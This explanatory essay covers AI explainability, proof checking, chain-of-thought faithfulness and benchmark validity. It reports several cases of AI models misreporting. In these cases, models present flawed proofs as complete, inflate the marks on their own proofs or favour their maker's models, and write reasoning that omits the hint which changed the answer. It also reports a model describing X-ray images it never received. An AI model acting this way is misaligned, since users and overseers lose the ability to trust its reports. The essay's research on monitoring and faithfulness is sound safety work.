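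The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining the networks without asthmatic patients or removing asthma from the inputs. They rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need repair. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network could then have recommended sending them home. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

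Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 10.86 per cent of whom had died. They used a model that adds up separate terms:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, and g is a fixed function that puts it on a scale where the terms can be added. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one feature, such as age, changes the risk score, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. The model has 46 features and 10 pairs, few enough for a doctor to look at every term. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly better than the 0.849 of the best unreadable model in the comparison.

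The asthma pattern appeared again, and the graphs also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect the cause was again earlier and more aggressive care. According to the abstract of Caruana's talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s network had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease too. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based method had produced no rules about them.

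The case is less conclusive than people sometimes claim. The neural network never advised on a real patient, and its reliance on asthma is only inferred from what the other models learned. The readable models also learned the misleading pattern. Their advantage was that a doctor who already knew asthma is dangerous could notice it. For chest pain, where the right answer is less obvious, the graph gave only grounds for suspicion, which somebody would have to investigate.

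### What the mistake could cost

A model can be both accurate and dangerous, as an invented example shows. A hospital has records of 1,000 asthmatics with pneumonia, all of whom received intensive care. Of these, 5 per cent died, compared with 10 per cent of the other patients. Without intensive care, 15 per cent of the asthmatics would have died.

A model trained on these records gives asthmatics a risk of 5 per cent and everyone else 10 per cent. A held-out test confirms that both figures are correct. The hospital then uses the model to decide whom to send home, starting with the patients at lowest risk. Of the next 1,000 asthmatics, 150 die instead of 50 because the hospital followed the model.

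The model correctly estimated a 5 per cent risk of death for patients with asthma, all of whom had received intensive care. The hospital needed to know their risk without intensive care, which was 15 per cent. More records of the same kind would only make the first estimate more precise, because they would also contain no asthmatics who went without intensive care. Deleting asthma from the inputs would not help either. If nothing else in the records indicated asthma, the model would assign these patients roughly the average risk, which is below 10 per cent and still too low.

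A trial would reveal the true figure, but Caruana and colleagues point out that it usually isn't ethical to vary patients' care just to get better data. The hospital's own records would also reveal it, but only after asthmatics had started dying at home, whereas an explanation lets a doctor object before that happens.

### Many models, one score

D'Amour and colleagues cite the asthma case as an example of a structural conflict between the training data and the intended use. Because the pattern is real in the data, any model that fits the data well will learn it, and retraining produces the same defect. Underspecification is a separate problem, which they compare to a system with more unknowns than equations, which also has many solutions.

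Suppose the amount of light varies between plants in a greenhouse, but each plant gets as many units of water (W) as of light (L). The models 2L, 2W and L + W then fit the growth records equally well. No held-out test from this greenhouse, however large, can separate them, because L and W are equal in every case. If a gardener then gives a plant five units of light and one of water, the models predict growth of 10, 2 and 6, respectively.

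To detect underspecification in real training procedures, D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in arbitrary details and gave them stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal what a model relies on. Some of these tests compare accuracy between groups of patients, others use data that differ from the training data in a known way, and others change one aspect of an input to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. Models with matching scores varied in how well they did on the stress tests, which suggests underspecification, because a structural conflict should make all the models worse in the same way.

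If many models tie on the held-out test, the one with the right structure may be among them, so engineers who find a way to select it would not lose any accuracy.

An explanation would show the gardener which of the three models she has, but not which is right. If she has 2L, she knows that it ignores water, but she still has to vary light and water separately to learn what makes plants grow. People who ask a system for its grounds may want to know what the model relies on or why the relationship holds in the world, and an explanation of the model answers only the first question.

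### A model that predicts orbits

Planetary motion is a good subject for studying this gap because physicists know the law behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts orbits had learned the law of gravitation. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, to predict each planet's next position from earlier positions. The model had 109 million parameters and was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. On systems not used in training, its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

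To find out what the transformer had learned, Vafa and colleagues examined its inductive bias, the kind of function it tends to learn from a few examples. In Newtonian mechanics, the future of an orbit depends only on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. A model that had learned this should treat two orbits alike when these quantities are similar. They created 100 small datasets in which the right output was a simple function of these quantities, and retrained the transformer separately on each. They compared the results with those of an oracle, a simple model that received the quantities directly. The transformer often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones.

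They then trained it to predict the force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law gives this as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. To see what law the transformer's outputs implied, they used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They repeated this on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all nonsensical. Three of them don't contain the distance, and none contains both masses. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle in all five samples.

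Representing masses may have been of little use in the transformer's training task, because a planet is so much lighter than its sun that its mass hardly affects its own path. Vafa and colleagues partly answer this objection with a second experiment on pairs of bodies closer in mass, in which the transformer also received two correct values from every orbit it had to extrapolate. The results were nearly the same.

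Their work on the board game Othello suggests that such models instead keep about as much information as the training task requires. Models trained on lists of moves almost always proposed legal ones. When asked to reconstruct the board, they often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the true one. Models whose inductive bias was closer to the true board also did better when retrained on new tasks about the board.

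Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't identify an unknown law that a model may have found, because investigators have to name a candidate law before they can test for it. The evidence on general-purpose language models is also thin. Three leading models of mid-2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly did badly when they had to fill in the forces for five solar systems, given ten known values for each. But the instructions didn't identify the numbers as forces, and the companies have since released stronger models.

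Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work by Lemos and others, in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data. The transformer's failure therefore doesn't show that neural networks in general can't recover physical laws. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) regards the cause of that failure as unresolved and also looks to inductive biases to explain it.

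### How deep an explanation has to go

Vafa and colleagues treat Kepler, who described the planets' elliptical orbits, as the predictor and Newton as the one who explained them. *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (Habaraduwa, 2024) treats Kepler's laws as the explanation and Gauss as the predictor. Gauss used 22 observations and an equation with six adjustable numbers to work out where the asteroid Ceres would reappear after an astronomer had lost it in the sun's glare. The two accounts are compatible, because Kepler's ellipses explain Gauss's forecast and Newton's law explains the ellipses. Anyone who demands an explanation from a system therefore has to specify what level of explanation they need.

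Habaraduwa adopts the physicist David Deutsch's standard that a good explanation is hard to vary. The Greek myth that explains the seasons by a goddess's bargain fails this standard because any other god or bargain would do as well. General relativity doesn't allow such substitutions, and it predicted black holes before anyone had observed one. Habaraduwa argues that models fitted to data lack this reach, even a readable decision tree, which shows where it splits the data but not why the feature matters.

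Gauss's work on Ceres complicates the argument a little, because he fitted numbers to data and still predicted a position well outside his observations. He could do so because his equation came from Kepler's laws, so his model already contained an explanation, much like the network with Newton's laws of motion built in.

### Explanations that led to an antibiotic

In drug discovery, an explanation has helped produce new knowledge. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, Wong, Zheng and colleagues (2024) measured how well 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of serious infections, and how toxic they were to human cells. They trained neural networks on the results and used them to score 12,076,365 compounds.

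A high score indicates only that a molecule looks promising, so Wong and colleagues searched each high-scoring molecule for a fragment that could account for its score. They used these fragments to group molecules into possible classes of antibiotic. They tested 283 compounds in the laboratory, about one for every 43,000 that the networks had scored. The active compounds were concentrated in the classes identified from the fragments. One class worked against bacteria resistant to the antibiotics methicillin and vancomycin, and reduced skin and thigh infections in mice.

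Chemists could have found some of these compounds from a ranked list without reasons. The fragments also gave them a claim about a whole family of molecules, including ones that nobody has made yet. Establishing that claim took experiments on bacteria and mice, and because these tested it directly, it mattered less whether the fragments exactly matched the networks' calculation. A misleading fragment would have wasted some time and led to a few inactive compounds. A bank has no such check to correct a misleading reason it gives a refused applicant.

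### Predictions that experiments can check

Scientists may not need explanations from a model if they can confirm its predictions by experiment. The best example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls it the most prominent case of accurate prediction without an explicit theory, and reports that the system's database covers more than 200 million proteins. Nobody could check all the predicted structures in a laboratory, but a biologist whose work depends on one of them can check that one.

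In the philosophy of science, *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) argues that opacity interferes with only a narrow set of scientific goals. It notes that the machine learning pioneers Leo Breiman and Vladimir Vapnik aimed for good prediction and regarded explanation as secondary. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) discusses the view that people can establish a model's reliability without understanding how it works internally. It recommends looking at the scientific methods around the model, because these may make its opacity more or less worrying.

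Shmueli adds that prediction can help scientists build theories by suggesting hypotheses and by providing a standard to compare theories against. If an unexplained model predicts much better than the best theory, the theory is probably missing something. If they predict about equally well, there may be little left to find.

The opposing view is that science needs more than correct outputs. *From inference to prediction* (2026) accepts that deep learning predicts accurately but sees a tension between its opacity and the transparency that open science aims for. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) discusses GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model that often beats traditional simulations without representing the physics of air. It follows the philosopher Mario Bunge in saying that such a model has no "conceptual handles" that anyone could question or prove wrong. When a black box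 fails, scientists only have a reason to retrain it, not to rethink their assumptions as they might have to when a theory fails. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) holds that an explanation must show why a system responds as it does to a disturbance, which is close to Pearl's distinction between observing and intervening.

Much of this disagreement depends on which claim people want to check. Forecasters can compare each GraphCast forecast with the actual weather within days, so they can rely on the model's record while conditions stay similar. But if a government asks how clearing a forest would change rainfall, it is asking about an intervention, and a good forecasting record is only indirect evidence. To trust the answer, the government would need either a comparable case or some reason to think the model represents how forests affect rain.

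The need for an explanation also depends on how quickly and safely people can test what the system suggests. Chemists can test an unexplained suggestion because a laboratory can add the compound to a dish of bacteria and learn by the next day whether it works. Testing the pneumonia model directly would mean sending asthmatics home and seeing how many died, so the hospital has to examine what the model relies on and ask a doctor whether it makes sense.

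## Does new reasoning need to be shown, and can it be relied on?

When an AI system offers a proof of an open conjecture, it has to show the argument, because the argument is a mathematician's evidence that the conclusion is true. She has no known answer to compare the conclusion with. She also can't test it as a chemist tests a compound, because examples can refute a claim about infinitely many cases but can't prove it. Whether she can rely on the argument depends on how well somebody can tell a sound argument from one that only looks sound.

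### Right answers and right arguments

Many mathematics benchmarks score only the final answer, usually a number, because a program can easily compare two numbers. Such a test can give full marks for bad reasoning. Suppose the problem is to find the largest number of regions made inside a circle by marking five points on its edge and joining every pair with a straight line. One, two, three and four points give 1, 2, 4 and 8 regions. A model that continues the pattern by doubling will answer 16, which is right. For six points, doubling again gives 32, but the right answer is 31. Anyone who read the model's solution for five points would have seen that it didn't justify the doubling.

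In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) measured how far models' ability to reach correct answers can differ from their ability to give sound arguments. They used the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students with six problems that require full proofs. Eleven leading models of the time each attempted every problem four times. Two experienced olympiad mathematicians marked each proof out of seven points.

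The best models of that period matched top human competitors in contests with numerical answers. But on these proofs the best one averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30 per cent, and seven of the eleven scored below 5 per cent. Flawed logic was the most common fault. Models also assumed that a pattern in small cases would continue, as in the example of the circle. Petrov and colleagues trace some odd behaviour to training that rewards a clearly marked final answer. For example, one model correctly worked out that every even number satisfied a condition, then gave only 2 as its final answer.

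Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem. The models almost always presented their proofs as complete. Bayes' rule shows how little such a claim is worth:

odds that the proof is right, given the claim = prior odds × P(claim | right) / P(claim | wrong)

If a model claims success whether or not its proof is right, the claim is no evidence that the proof is right. If it solves one problem in twenty and claims success on all twenty, each claim has a one in twenty chance of being true. Similarly, a convincing argument is evidence for its conclusion only if the system would have produced a less convincing one for a false conclusion.

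Petrov and colleagues also asked three models to mark the proofs, giving them a marking scheme and a correct solution. Two inflated the totals badly. One, o3-mini, gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points, while the human markers gave them 0.9. The third model came closer to the human marks but favoured proofs by models from its own maker, OpenAI.

These scores are now out of date. *MathArena* (2025) tested newer models later that year, and they still scored below 40 per cent on the proofs of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98 per cent on the 2026 USA olympiad, in an evaluation where people reviewed all the automatic marks. At this level, models now do almost as well on proofs as on final answers.

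Models do worse when the claim they are asked to prove is false. *Beyond Benchmarks* includes a test of 87 items, drawn from recent research papers, that measures whether models reject false claims. Models often offer proofs of these claims instead. This keeps P(claim | wrong) high in the formula above, so a confident proof from such a model is weak evidence until somebody checks it.

Checking AI answers to research-level problems takes a lot of expert work. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) describes First Proof, a project in which ten researchers each supplied a problem they had solved but not yet published. Four AI systems tried all ten, and it took 30 mathematicians to assess the results. The best system, from ETH Zurich, solved six, and three problems were not solved by any system. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thought the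 unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature. If she is right, a good record on problems close to published work may not carry over to more original reasoning.

First Proof admitted only publicly available systems, and developers' unreleased models may have been stronger. OpenAI had tried an internal model on an earlier set of First Proof problems in February. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

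### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker can do part of the experts' work. OpenAI and many mathematicians use one called Lean, a programming language for stating and proving theorems. A person or a system must first translate the theorem and its proof into Lean. If a wrong sign breaks the argument, Lean rejects the proof.

A proof checker makes the author's trustworthiness much less important. Unless the checker has a fault, Lean will not accept a proof of a false formal statement, so acceptance is strong evidence that the statement is true, even if the proof comes from a model that often states guesses as fact.

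But the guarantee covers only the formal statement. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs mathematics benchmarks, says a solution that passes Lean's checks deserves confidence as long as the problem statement is formalised correctly. A small mistake can change what the statement means. For example, the twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. This can be written as "for every number N, there is a prime p greater than N such that p + 2 is also prime". If the translator leaves out "greater than N", the primes 3 and 5 are enough to prove the statement. Lean would correctly accept that proof, but it would not help prove the conjecture.

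Formal statements do sometimes differ from the problems they are meant to express. In a Lean community (2022) discussion, users noted that the formal version of a 1961 olympiad problem in an AI study was weaker than the original. One of them had read claims about AI systems solving olympiad problems and assumed they meant the real ones. Epoch AI had an AI system formalise 18 of the 68 problems in one of its benchmarks, and warns that errors may remain although the statements are fairly simple. If one system writes both the statement and the proof, a misunderstanding of the problem can affect both, and the proof checker can't detect it.

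A reader also has to check for extra axioms and for unproved steps, which authors can mark with a placeholder in Lean. Formalisation can still save a lot of work, because to accept a result a mathematician needs to study the statement and the definitions behind it, which may fill a page, rather than a proof that fills hundreds.

The main obstacle has been producing the formal proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* found in spring 2026 that general-purpose models couldn't yet use Lean reliably on difficult research problems, and cited specialised systems that can cost over $50 per problem. OpenAI has since shown that a company with enough computing power can do much better. On 1 August it released ten research results from an internal model, each with a Lean proof (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, 2026).

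### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released a much larger collection of new results from an unreleased model, with Lean proofs for many of them (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). The collection contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service.

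About 42 per cent of the main results in OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The others relied on arguments in ordinary mathematical prose. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could have flaws.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on, a small example of common-cause failure. OpenAI also revised 14 more, some to repair a proof and at least one only to correct a citation.

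The 17 manuscripts make up 2.4 per cent of the release, but this figure is weak evidence of the true error rate, because OpenAI found the problems in its own audit, within a day. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* also reports a company representative as saying that about half the results had gone out without full verification. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he suspects more errors will emerge. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable, but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that lack a Lean version.

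Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the manuscripts are the results OpenAI judged significant enough to publish. Readers therefore can't tell how often the model produced a proof that looked finished but was wrong, and they would need to know that to judge the unformalised proofs.

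Other experts have mostly commented on the importance of the results and the quality of the writing. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are distributed, has no zeros in a certain region. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote that a human would get an "instant Fields Medal" for it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Michael Douglas of Harvard spoke of a new era for mathematics. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other authors comparatively well. None of these early reactions is a completed check of a long proof. Researchers said that validating all the work could take years, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn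 against sharing research*.

A Lean proof doesn't remove every doubt. In September, OpenAI published a solution, with a Lean proof, to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared the Lean proof with the accompanying paper and found that they do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem probably holds. But Lean never checked the argument in the paper, which is what a mathematician would study to learn why the equations break down.

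Lean also does not test whether a result is new or interesting. Scientific American reports that the key step in one recent OpenAI result combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019, and that the company seemed to overlook this in its first announcement. In the First Proof test, several solutions reused phrases and notation from an earlier paper without citing it.

Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true, partly so that they can use the method elsewhere. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), written by a mathematician, describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the advisory group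 of mathematicians OpenAI consulted called publication a first step towards human understanding.

Reading such proofs can reveal further results. In December, independent researchers noticed that one of OpenAI's proofs also solved a harder problem than the one the model had worked on, according to Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*. The problem concerns how large a circuit must be to carry out a given computation. A checker could not have found this, because it tests only the statement it is given.

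Outsiders cannot check an argument that is kept secret. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical theory. The company kept the 1,147-page proof unpublished while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced of the proof before releasing it. Hindustan Times reported this about a month after the company's earlier results had shown how such claims can go wrong. Until outsiders can read the proof, or at least run a formal version, they can judge it only by the model's record and the company's word.

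### Research that no program can check

Most new reasoning isn't deductive, so no checker can verify it. In empirical research, a conclusion depends on which data the researchers chose, whether the experiment could have detected the effect, and what else might explain the result.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent and asked the paper's authors to review what it wrote. The agents couldn't look up the findings, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question. Each agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, additional computing power for experiments, and web access.

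The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. They found that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. The agents had proposed hypotheses much like those of the human researchers, but rejected them on the basis of small datasets that the agents had assembled by hand or generated artificially, and presented the negative results as substantial findings. A real effect can easily go undetected in a small dataset, so these results are weak evidence against the hypotheses.

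More criticism might not have saved the papers. The agents sent their drafts to automatic reviewers through dozens of rounds of revision without an acceptance. The reviews raised many of the points that the human experts later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They had spent less than half of the $3,000 when they finished.

The study is small, and its reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Blind review would avoid both problems, but it is unreliable in other ways. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Companies have since released stronger models, so the result may not hold for long.

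The agents' engineering was easier to check than their conclusions because a program crash is easy to notice. The reviewers could tell that a conclusion was unsupported only by seeing how the agent had chosen its data, which a summary of the conclusions alone would have left out.

### Does the written reasoning report how the answer arose?

Current language models often write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may not faithfully explain how the model reached its answer. Researchers can rarely observe directly what the model computed, but they can look for mismatches between its stated reasoning and its behaviour. The simplest way is to plant a hint in the prompt.

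The tester first asks a multiple-choice question without a hint and records the answer, say B. She then asks the same question with a hint that points to a different option, say D. The hint might be a remark that the user thinks the answer is D, or a series of sample questions whose correct answers are all D. If the model now answers D, the hint probably caused the change, because nothing else in the question is different. Finally, she checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint as a reason. If it instead gives only subject-matter reasons for D, it omits what changed the answer.

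Suppose 200 out of 1,000 answers change to D when the hint is added, and the chain of thought cites the hint as a reason in 60 of those 200, or 30 per cent. Some answers would have changed anyway, because models' answers are partly random. The tester can estimate how many by repeating the questions without the hint. If 20 answers change to D in the repeat, the hint accounts for about 180 of the 200.

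Turpin and colleagues introduced tests of this kind in 2023. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises their finding that models can use the chain of thought to rationalise answers they derived from superficial cues. The models tested in 2023 wrote out their reasoning only when asked. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* extended the test to reasoning models, which companies train to think at length before answering.

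Training models to reason seems to help. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary models. The comparison used a single benchmark and only hints about what the user believed, so its result may not apply to other influences. *Lie to Me* also cites evidence that a model's thinking text may be more faithful than the answer it shows the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies this difference in models that anyone can download.

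A hint test can detect only the influences that the tester planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) therefore looked for unfaithful reasoning without hints, for instance by asking pairs of questions that can't both be answered yes. Suppose a model answers yes to both "Is the Rhine longer than the Elbe?" and "Is the Elbe longer than the Rhine?", with a plausible argument each time. Something other than the rivers' lengths, perhaps a tendency to answer yes, has influenced at least one answer, and neither argument mentions it. Reasoning models did better on these tests but were still not fully faithful.

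Researchers have also edited the chain of thought to see whether the answer depends on it. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut the text short or inserted mistakes, and found that models could still reach the right answer. This suggests the text sometimes contributes little to the result. It is weaker evidence than a hint test, though, because a model may have detected the inserted mistake and corrected for it.

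METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued in a 2025 post that a chain of thought may be highly informative even when it is unfaithful by the standard of these tests. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out intermediate steps, the text has to contain some of the real work. A model could hide its use of a simple hint much more easily than a calculation it can only do in writing. Developers who read these texts to catch bad behaviour care about monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect from the text what the model is doing. Monitorability can be low even when everything in the text is true, because the text may omit the most important factor. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than earlier models.

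### When a valid argument is enough

An argument can be valid without being a faithful report of how the model reached its answer. For example, a model may recall from its training data that the first n odd numbers add up to n², and then write a correct proof by induction. The proof had no part in producing the answer, but a mathematician can check it and accept the theorem. Conversely, if the model in the circle example writes that it assumed the number of regions would keep doubling, it has described its reasoning accurately but proved nothing.

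The reader can therefore ignore faithfulness when an argument is a complete proof, but not when it only makes its conclusion more likely. Suppose a doctor asks a system whether a patient should have surgery and mentions that she is inclined to operate. The system recommends surgery and gives five reasons, all of them true. If her remark tipped the answer, the system might have argued equally well against surgery had she leaned the other way. The fraction in Bayes' rule would then be close to 1, and the five reasons, however persuasive, would tell her little about which option is better.

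She can't see this from the text, because each reason holds up when checked on its own. But she can ask again without the remark, or with the opposite one, and see whether the recommendation changes. If it does, her opinion influenced the answer. If it doesn't, she has ruled out that influence but still has to judge whether the system left out any reasons against surgery.

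## How can a system score well for the wrong reasons?

Some high-scoring systems rely on clues that have little to do with the task. Researchers have found this by altering whole benchmarks, either removing information a system should need or changing details that shouldn't matter. A doctor can run a similar test on a small scale by repeating her question without mentioning her own opinion, to see whether it influenced the answer. A score can also mislead because the test measures something other than what its name suggests, or because the result depends heavily on how the testers calculated it.

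### Right answers from the wrong clues

A shortcut is a pattern that gives right answers on a test but isn't what the system was meant to use, like the rulers in the skin-lesion example. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) describes a well-known real case, in which an image classifier did well on held-out pictures of horses. Heat maps showed that it was relying on a photographer's tag, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. The classifier no longer recognised a horse when the researchers removed the tag from the picture, and it labelled a car a horse when they pasted the tag onto the car's picture.

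Language models that accept images can score well on medical questions without seeing the images that accompany them. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) stress-tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The sets, called NEJM and JAMA after the medical journals, pair a short case description with images such as X-rays. GPT-5 answered 80.9 per cent of the NEJM questions correctly with the images and 67.6 per cent without them. On the JAMA questions, removing the images lowered its score by less than four percentage points.

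That isn't a fault in itself, because a case description may contain enough information for a diagnosis. Clinicians who reviewed the benchmarks judged that the text alone was enough for most of the JAMA questions. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Some simply ask for the diagnosis. Each has five options, so random guessing would get about 35 right. Without the images, GPT-5 got 66 right, or 37.7 per cent, which is far too many to put down to luck. If it knew a fraction k of the answers and guessed the rest at random, then

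k + 0.2(1 − k) = 0.377

which gives a k of about 0.22. On this reckoning, it got the answers to about 39 questions from something other than the image. GPT-4o, an older model, scored only 3.4 per cent because it usually declined to answer. Declining was arguably the best response, but the scoring rule treated it as an error.

To find out where the answers came from, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with options from other questions. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell as they replaced more of them, to 20 per cent when they had replaced all four. The model therefore seems to have relied on how the right answer and the original wrong options go together. It may have memorised some of the questions, many of which are online, or learned which diagnosis is usually right in a familiar set of options. With the images, the same replacements raised its accuracy from 66.3 to 90.9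 per cent, presumably because the new options were easier to rule out.

The evidence that trivial edits change the results is weaker, because the changes are small enough that they could be due to chance. Without images, shuffling the answer options lowered GPT-5's score from 37.7 to 32.0 per cent, a difference of ten questions, and left o4-mini's score unchanged. With images, shuffling raised GPT-5's score by about as much.

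In another test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 83.3 to 51.7 per cent. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read. GPT-5 also still scored well above chance, so it must often use the image. Its benchmark score probably combines reading images with guessing from the options, in proportions that can't be determined from the score.

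The models' explanations didn't expose the shortcut. The models sometimes gave the right answer and justified it by describing features of an image they had never received.

### When patients contradict their test results

*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) tested seven models on clean and altered versions of written cases, with 40 pairs for each of six kinds of alteration. The alterations included adding irrelevant detail or emotional language, telling events out of order, and changing the patient's age or sex. On a task about recognising urgent cases, five of the seven models got 39 of the 40 clean versions right.

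The largest differences between the leading models appeared when a patient's story contradicted the medical evidence. In one case, the patient denies drinking, but blood tests point to liver damage from alcohol. GPT-5 reversed 9 of the 33 judgements (27.3 per cent) it had got right on the clean versions. DeepSeek, a Chinese model that anyone can download, reversed 2 of its 34 (5.9 per cent).

The leading models can still handle some untidy cases. When patients described urgent symptoms in everyday language, each of the four largest models reversed only 2 of its 39 correct judgements. The cases came from clinicians at a single institution, and another language model marked the answers, although it agreed well with clinicians on a sample. Shen and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 defers to patients because its developer trained it to be agreeable, but they measured only its answers, so they can't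 confirm this.

Stress tests can produce misleading scores too. One of the seven models was a compressed version of a larger one, and it reversed only 5.3 per cent of its judgements when patients contradicted the evidence, which looks slightly better than DeepSeek's result. But when the cases contained irrelevant detail, its answers included very little of the information a doctor would need. It scored 1.06 on an index of useful content, compared with 4.98 for GPT-5. (The published formula can't produce values this high, so it probably omits a scaling factor. If that factor was the same for every model, the comparison still holds.) Shen and colleagues compare the compressed model to a badly scarred liver, whose blood tests can return to normal because few cells remain to leak enzymes.

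A small model given extra medical training reversed half of its correct judgements when patients contradicted the evidence, while the same model without that training reversed 27.3 per cent.

### Tests that measure something else

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into an ability, a task that stands in for it, and a scoring rule. In GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, the ability is multi-step reasoning, the task is to solve short word problems, and the rule requires an exact match on the final answer. The task may be a poor stand-in for the ability. For example, the American maths contest AIME bars calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score would therefore not predict how well the model handles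 larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences, published up to 2024. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it claims to measure. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query from a request in plain English. Only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, which can matter a lot when a benchmark is small. If two models score 80 and 84 per cent on 200 questions, the gap is only about one standard error, and a new set of questions could easily reverse their order.

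A benchmark may be valid even if its authors gave no evidence that it is. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately. Still, the review suggests that people often have to work out for themselves what a score means.

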